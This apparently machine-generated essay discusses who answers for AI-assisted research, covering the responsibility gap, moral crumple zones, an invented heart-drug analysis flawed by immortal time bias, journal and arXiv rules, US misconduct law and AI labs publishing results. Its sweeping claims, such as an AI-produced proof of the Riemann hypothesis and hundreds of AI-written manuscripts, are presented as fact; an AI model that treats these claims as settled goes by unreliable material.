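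Asking an expert to verify each output and take responsibility for it doesn't always settle who answers for the result. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells and is used where there is no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The same problem arises when AI systems produce research faster than qualified people can read it.

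One objection is that people choose to use unpredictable machines and are responsible for that choice. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be at fault for failing to warn buyers, but thinks society can't realistically do without such machines. This defence is weaker in science, where a researcher can nearly always delay a paper or label a result as unverified. Another objection is that the law often makes people pay for harm they did not control, as when an employer has to compensate the victims of an employee's mistake. Matthias later proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility for machines in *From coder to creator* (2009). In any case, the gap mostly concerns blame, since a person can explain and correct an error whether or not they could have prevented it.

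The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in 2019. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can become a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that a signal had been sent to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the operators, misled partly by the panel, took much of the blame.

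People who sign for a result can fairly be held responsible for it if they were free to refuse. They accepted the risk, and excusing them would let anyone escape blame by pointing at the machine. But suppose a company requires one employee to approve sixty AI analyses a day and overrules most refusals. The employee controls very little, and since automation bias affects even experienced people, the company could have foreseen that errors would get through. Spreading the blame among many designers and managers might leave nobody with a strong reason to be careful, but the company could instead name the manager who set the quota as the person who answers for the results.

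A rule that some human must always take the blame would close Matthias's responsibility gap by creating moral crumple zones, where people are blamed for failures they had little control over. It seems better to name in advance who must explain and correct a result, and to decide on blame afterwards, according to what each person could have known and done.

### Owning a judgement

*When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, September 2026) argues that institutions spend too much effort finding out whether someone used AI. Ye is concerned about what the paper calls unowned judgement, where AI has shaped a decision or claim and no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it.

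Ye's main example is a referee who includes a criticism that a model wrote. Ye thinks this can be acceptable if the referee has independently assessed the criticism, agrees with it, and can defend it from their own understanding of the paper. A referee who submits an objection they can't evaluate fails this test, even if they reworded every sentence themselves. Software that detects AI-written text can't tell these two referees apart. A record of who wrote what isn't enough either, because it shows where a judgement came from but not whether anyone has adopted it.

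Journalists can have the opposite problem. A journalist who has checked every fact and is ready to defend the whole article may still lose credit by disclosing the use of AI. Ye discusses interviews with staff in Chinese newsrooms, where many people used AI for drafting and translation but avoided telling colleagues, who might think them lazy or careless. Hiding AI use makes errors harder to trace, so Ye wants institutions to protect honest disclosure and to identify a few important decisions that somebody must be able to explain, endorse and correct.

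Ye's position paper relies on two illustrative cases, so nobody yet knows how well its test works in practice. A referee might also meet some parts of the test but not others, by agreeing with a criticism and reciting a model's defence of it without ever having assessed it. Questions the referee could not have prepared for would better show whether they had assessed the criticism.

The test would also be far too strict if applied to a whole paper, since probably none of Hardwig's 99 physicists would pass. It works better for one judgement at a time. The physicist who calibrated a detector should own the judgement that the calibration is right, and the guarantor should own the judgement that the collaboration's checks were good enough.

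People can answer for a result later only if they remember what they decided. Schaffner and Torgler (2026), in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, recommend recording, at the time of the work, the important choices, the alternatives that researchers rejected, the points where a human overruled the AI, and the decisions about validation.

### A wrong analysis that passed every check

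An invented case shows how these duties divide. A heart specialist gives an AI agent the records of 1,000 patients who survived a heart attack and asks whether a drug reduces deaths over the following year. The drug has no effect. In the first six months, before anyone starts the drug, 100 patients die. Half of the remaining 900 then start it, and over the next six months 45 patients die in each group.

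The agent counts everyone who ever took the drug as treated and everyone else as untreated.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Untreated | 550 | 145 | 26% |

After the six-month point, 45 of the 450 patients in each group died. Including earlier deaths makes the drug seem to cut the death rate by 62%, because patients had to survive for six months to receive it, so all 100 early deaths fell in the untreated group. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

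The analysis passes every check that the author arranges. Re-running the code gives the same numbers. A model from another company writes a new program from the description of the method and gets the same result. Records from a second hospital show the same pattern, and the agent had registered its definition of "treated" before it saw any data on deaths. The checks tested whether the agent had carried out its plan properly and whether the pattern held elsewhere, but the mistake was in the plan. Two years after publication, an epidemiologist reads the paper and notices the mistake.

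The author answers for the claim that the drug saves lives. Whether or not they were at fault, they have to explain how the analysis defined the two groups, retract or correct the paper, and try to warn doctors who may be prescribing the drug because of it.

Blame does depend on what the author did. The author chose the four checks and should have been able to say that none of them tested the comparison. An author who had asked an epidemiologist about the definition of "treated" and was wrongly reassured would deserve fairly little blame, but one who never noticed that the agent had chosen a definition would deserve much more. By Ye's test, the second author never owned the judgement that the two groups were comparable, although the paper depended on it.

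The reviewer answers for the review. If the review called the comparison fair, the reviewer should be able to say why, and can't if a model wrote that sentence and the reviewer just left it in. A reviewer whom the editor asked only to check the code answers only for that check, and the editor has to explain why nobody who understood this kind of study read the paper. The author and the journal must correct the paper. Reviewers are usually anonymous, so readers can't question them directly, and only the editor can ask them to explain what they wrote.

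The author's hospital or university answers for the conditions in which the author worked. It should have kept the records of the analysis, and it has to investigate fairly if someone alleges misconduct. If it had pressed its doctors to publish an AI analysis every month without giving them access to a statistician, and then blamed the heart specialist alone, it would be making the specialist take blame that it shares.

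The developer answers for the agent's design and testing, and for what it told users the agent could do. Immortal time bias is a well-known mistake, so a developer that advertised the agent for medical studies should have tested it on data where this bias can arise. As Peters argues, the model's opacity is no excuse, because the developer can test the model without understanding how it works inside. A clear warning that an expert should review the study design would reduce the developer's blame. Even if the developer failed to test the agent, the author would have the same duty to correct the paper, since several parties can each owe a full explanation of their own part.

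The developer also has a duty to reproduce the mistake, find out which versions of the agent make it, and warn everyone who used those versions. Nobody else can easily do this. The agent may have used the same definition in hundreds of other studies, and the author can correct only one of them. If users ran the agent on their own computers, the developer may not know who they are and would have to publish the warning.

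## How authorship, review and misconduct rules divide responsibility

In the heart-drug example, the author, the reviewer, the hospital and the developer each bore some responsibility. Current rules cover the first three in much more detail than the developer. Journals, preprint servers and funders write most of these rules. They can penalise people who want to publish or need grants, but they have little power over the company that built the agent.

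### Authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects authors to have contributed to the research, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for all of it. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, so humans are responsible for whatever they submit with a chatbot's help. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in every field, adds that AI tools are not legal entities and so can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement (COPE, 2023). The American Mathematical Society repeats COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial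 Intelligence*, the publisher Springer also refuses to list language models as authors because nobody can hold them accountable.

ICMJE reasons that humans are responsible for AI-assisted material because chatbots can't be. That doesn't follow on its own, since perhaps nobody is responsible, which is the gap Matthias described. But the rule works as a condition of publication, because a journal can refuse to publish a paper until a person accepts responsibility for it. In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock (2024) similarly describes an author's main job as authorising the paper as a fair account of the evidence, whoever wrote the text.

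How much responsibility each author accepts depends on where the paper appears. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, tells authors that each of them takes full responsibility for a paper's entire contents. Taken literally, this makes each of the Higgs measurement's 5,154 authors answer for every calibration. ICMJE's requirement is more achievable. Each author must make sure that somebody investigates any question about the work, and must know which colleague is responsible for which part. When an AI system did one of the parts, no colleague is responsible for it by default, so the authors have to decide which of them will be.

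Authors must also disclose how they used AI, and many apparently don't. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which only 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting to medical journals disclosed any use. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. If the two sets of papers are comparable, fewer than half of the authors who used AI disclosed it. Some of the others may not have had to, since some publishers exempt corrections of grammar and style. But ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* tells editors to ask about AI use and warns that authors may conceal it even when asked.

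### Reviewers

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* requires referees to follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI. They must keep the manuscript confidential, disclose their use of AI to the journal, and ensure that what they submit is valid. So a referee may use a model to draft a criticism if the journal allows it, but must still judge whether the criticism is right.

Many journals don't allow AI in peer review. AJMC's *How Medical Journals Are Grappling With AI in Peer Review* describes a 2024 study of the top 100 medical journals, in which 46 prohibited it, 32 permitted it with conditions and 22 gave no guidance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has banned grant reviewers from using AI since 2023. These bans are mainly meant to protect confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot shares it with a third party.

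A journal could meet that objection by running a model on its own computers. It would then have to decide whether it can rely on referees to assess the model's output, which is much harder to police. A ban also has a drawback, since AI reviewers often raise sound criticisms that human referees miss. Some referees use AI anyway. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences.

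### When unchecked output is misconduct

In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research that the Public Health Service funds, including all research NIH funds. Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the person more likely than not departed significantly from their field's accepted practices, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

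A new version of the rule defines "intentionally", "knowingly" and "recklessly" for the first time. Institutions must apply it to allegations received since 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. Acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. Recklessness matters most for AI. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a note for lawyers' clients, quotes its definition as proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Foley's *Research Misconduct* reports that ORI first proposed the phrase "without proper caution despite a known risk".

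The change of wording would matter in a hypothetical case like this one. A researcher asks a model to copy 200 measurements from old papers into a table, and the model makes up 12 of them. If the researcher knows that models do this and publishes the table without checking it, the researcher is indifferent to the risk. If the researcher instead compares 20 randomly chosen entries with the papers and finds no mistakes, which would happen about 27% of the time, the researcher is not indifferent, though someone might say the check was not cautious enough.

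In *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018), which the same client note discusses, an administrative law judge held that a listed author can be liable for recklessly permitting false material that somebody else produced. The same reasoning should apply when a model produced it.

In August 2026, ORI published guidance on how the rule applies to generative AI. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, from the consulting firm Ankura, explains that ORI left the legal standard unchanged. Fabrication concerns data or results, so an invented reference may fall outside the definition unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. The table applies the rule to several cases, assuming in the first, third and fourth that the author was at least reckless.

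| What the author did | Likely position under the US rule |
|---|---|
| Reported measurements that a model had invented | Fabrication |
| Left invented references in an ordinary research paper | Usually outside the definition |
| Left invented references in a literature review | Can be fabrication |
| Used AI text that took another person's work without credit | Can be plagiarism |
| Hid the fact that AI wrote the text | Usually outside the definition |
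| Published the heart-drug comparison in good faith | Honest error |

An act outside the definition can still break other rules. Ohio State's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Research Guidelines* call undisclosed AI text unacceptable but mostly not plagiarism, and the university refers such cases to the sponsor or the college. ICMJE warns that journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances. NIH (2026) lists hallucinated references among its misconduct concerns and refuses to consider grant applications that AI substantially developed. The three bodies may therefore mean different offences by "misconduct".

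The heart-drug paper could harm far more patients than an invented reference, yet it is the clearest case of honest error in the table. It makes sense to reserve a charge that can end a career for people who invented something or didn't care whether they had. But misconduct law then gives little protection against wrong analyses that nobody checked properly. That protection could also weaken over time, because the standard depends on accepted practice. If a field came to accept analyses that no human had read, publishing one would no longer be a significant departure from it.

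### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June, places responsibility for correctness, and for complete and accurate citations, "exclusively with the human authors". A working group of 16 wrote the declaration after a conference in Leiden. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

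A proof assistant can't check whether authors have met their duty to cite, as the uncredited ideas in OpenAI's August results showed. Alper and colleagues ask authors to search for the sources behind a result, and to say so in the paper if they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily. They also suggest that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in AI-produced work, and formal verification where appropriate.

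*Nature* supported the Leiden Declaration in an editorial. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* reports that some critics argued that AI will become an integral part of science and that mathematicians should embrace it, while others thought the declaration did not go far enough.

The word "exclusively" is too strong, because an author's duty doesn't cancel the developer's. The working group probably meant only that authors can't blame the software, since the declaration also asks collaborations with industry to meet the standards it sets for mathematicians. But a company whose model omits citations could still quote the sentence in its defence. The sentence also assumes a human author, but a model wrote nearly all the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release.

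### arXiv's ban and its cap

The declaration has no penalties, but arXiv introduced one in May 2026. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted AI-generated content without checking it properly. A moderator flags the paper, a section chair confirms the evidence, and the authors can appeal. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will. Maruccia, writing for TechSpot, gives examples of such evidence, including a chatbot's leftover question about whether the user would like any changes.

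Someone who leaves that question in a paper has almost certainly not read it, so the ban should punish few innocent people. But an author can easily delete the question without checking the mathematics. The ban therefore catches the most careless authors and misses most of the others. That may be all arXiv intended. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the penalty was largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly.

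Invented references are the best available measure of unchecked work, because checking whether a reference exists takes about a minute. A study of 2.5 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, reported by ChatAI, found that about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first weeks of 2026 one in 277. *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content 'Welcome but Unenforceable'*, an Inside Higher Ed article, reports that Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and colleagues found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. In the same article, Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomes arXiv's ban but doubts that it can work on such a scale.

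arXiv's cap, introduced on 1 October, is cruder because it limits everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. The figure for 2025 is from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum*, and the one for October is from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

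| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, under the cap | 42,152 |

Submissions grew by 51% in the year to September 2026, or about 3.5% a month on average. In October they grew by 4.4%, so the cap had no obvious effect in its first month. One month is too short to tell whether they would have grown more without it.

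The news site The Insider explains that a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can easily get round the cap by taking turns to submit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do so. The cap may work better against people who submit many poor papers alone. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors do this and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time.

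For those authors the cap reduces the advantage of retrying, because rejected papers count towards the limit. Suppose moderators wrongly let through 10% of worthless papers, and that their mistakes are independent. An author who submits 20 such papers in a month has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, while an author limited to two has a 19% chance. The cap doesn't make the papers that arXiv accepts more reliable, and it delays an author's third paper of the month whether or not the paper is good.

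### Recording who judged what

An editor can't tell from a statement that "AI was used" which parts of a paper to examine. In *Who is responsible when AI helps to write science?*, Braun (2026) proposes a more specific record called CRediT-AI. Many journals already use CRediT, a list of 14 standard roles such as methodology, software and writing, to show what each author did. According to IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, Braun's framework would make AI involvement visible, specify where it shaped the human contributions, and leave responsibility for scientific claims with human researchers.

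A record like this might have helped with the heart-drug paper. If the methodology entry had shown that the agent defined "treated" and that no author had changed the definition, an editor would have had good reason to send the paper to an epidemiologist. The editor could not have learned this from the general statement that AI helped with the analysis.

The AI-Generated Science standard proposes labelling reviews as human, human with AI, or AI adopted by a human. The last label is the most useful because it covers a case that people usually hide, in which a model wrote the review and a person adopted it. But referees choose the label themselves. A referee who adopted a criticism after an hour with the paper would choose the same label as one who adopted it after ten seconds, although only the first could own the judgement in Ye's sense.

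Contribution logs record more than labels do. *Be transparent*, from the publisher Frontiers, advises researchers to document which decisions were theirs and which outputs came from AI whenever AI had a large effect on the work. Some of its advice on checking is good, such as running code on cases with known answers. To check an interpretation, it suggests regenerating the AI's answer two or three times to see whether it is stable, and then criticising it. Regenerating the answer is a weak check, because a model that misreads the data once will often misread them the same way again.

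A log is better at disproving a claim of careful checking than at proving one. If a referee approved a 40-page paper 30 seconds after opening it, the log shows that they did not read it. If the file was open for three hours, the referee may have read every line or may have been doing something else. A log can also show that a human overruled the AI, which is some evidence of independent thought, but referees who know that editors look for this can overrule a few harmless points to appear independent.

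Logs matter most after an error, when an institution has to work out what someone knew. Ankura warns that the evidence may be scattered across personal devices, browser sessions and chat histories that soon disappear. Software meant to detect AI text can't replace these records, because ORI accepts its output as a lead but never as the sole basis for a finding. Keeping prompts and outputs therefore also protects researchers. Ankura says that being open about AI use can help defend against certain allegations, although it doesn't rule out a finding of misconduct.

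### Whether the rules burden the right people

Someone could object that these rules make authors responsible for work they can't check. An AI agent can run an analysis that draws on four specialties when its user was trained in only one. The agent's developer knows more about how it fails and has more money to test it, but the author signs the paper and so faces any retraction. The rules seem to create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

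The usual reply is that authors are free not to publish. Someone who must answer for a result they can't check has a reason to find someone who can, or to leave it unpublished. Shared responsibility would weaken that reason, because each party could hope that another had checked the result.

Whether the reply works depends on how often errors come to light. Let B be what a paper is worth to its author, L the cost to the author of an exposed error, p the chance that the paper is wrong, and c the chance that somebody finds the error. An author who thinks only of their career will publish without checking if doing so beats both checking and giving up, and the expected cost of publishing unchecked is

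p · c · L

Suppose publishing a paper gains its author the equivalent of ten weeks of work, an exposed error loses them 100 weeks, and 30% of such papers are wrong. A careful check takes four weeks and lowers the chance of error to 5%. If every error is exposed, the expected loss is 30 weeks without a check and nine weeks with one, including the time spent checking. An author who can check will therefore do so, and one who can't will not publish. If only one error in ten is exposed, the expected loss is three weeks without a check and 4.5 weeks with one. Both authors will then publish unchecked, even though they bear full responsibility under the rules.

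The figures on references suggest the second situation is common. COPE told authors in February 2023 that they were fully responsible for whatever AI wrote, and the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference then rose about tenfold in three years. It might have risen faster without the rule, and most authors still cite no invented references. But accepting responsibility did not lead a growing minority to spend a minute checking each reference, and checking an analysis takes far longer.

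The reply is right in principle, but it needs enforcement, and it applies only to people who can refuse. It is much weaker for a junior researcher whose department demands frequent papers. It also helps if authors have an alternative to publishing or hiding an unchecked result. RMF24 describes Hexagon, a new site that collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that mathematicians still have to verify and understand. Authors who post a result there signal that they don't yet vouch for it, so readers who need a reliable theorem will know to look elsewhere.

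### When the developer is the publisher

None of these rules blocked OpenAI's October release. The company used its own repository, so no journal required a human author and no server limited the number of papers. At two a month, one person would need about 30 years to submit the remaining 719 manuscripts to arXiv. The US misconduct rule covers only research with Public Health Service funding. The Leiden Declaration says that blog posts and press releases can't replace peer review, but companies don't have to follow it.

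Developers that publish results themselves have therefore mostly chosen their own duties. OpenAI accepted the duty to correct errors when it withdrew or revised faulty manuscripts. It has given much of the duty to explain the results to outside experts, whom it calls shepherds, though they didn't produce the results and aren't obliged to defend them. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, which could be a serious problem in a journal because COPE's 2025 guidelines make uncertain accountability a reason to retract a paper, as Library Learning Space (2025) reports.

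Responsibility is clearer for Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a named mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released it and readers know whom to ask. A company could do the same for a large release by naming a guarantor for each family of results. The guarantor would say what checks each proof had passed, answer objections and publish corrections. For the October results with a Lean proof, the guarantor would mainly check that the formal statement matched the claim and that the paper credited earlier ideas. For the others, the guarantor would need a specialist to read the argument. OpenAI might not find enough specialists, and would then have to hold back some of the manuscripts, as it has done with its Yang–Mills proof.
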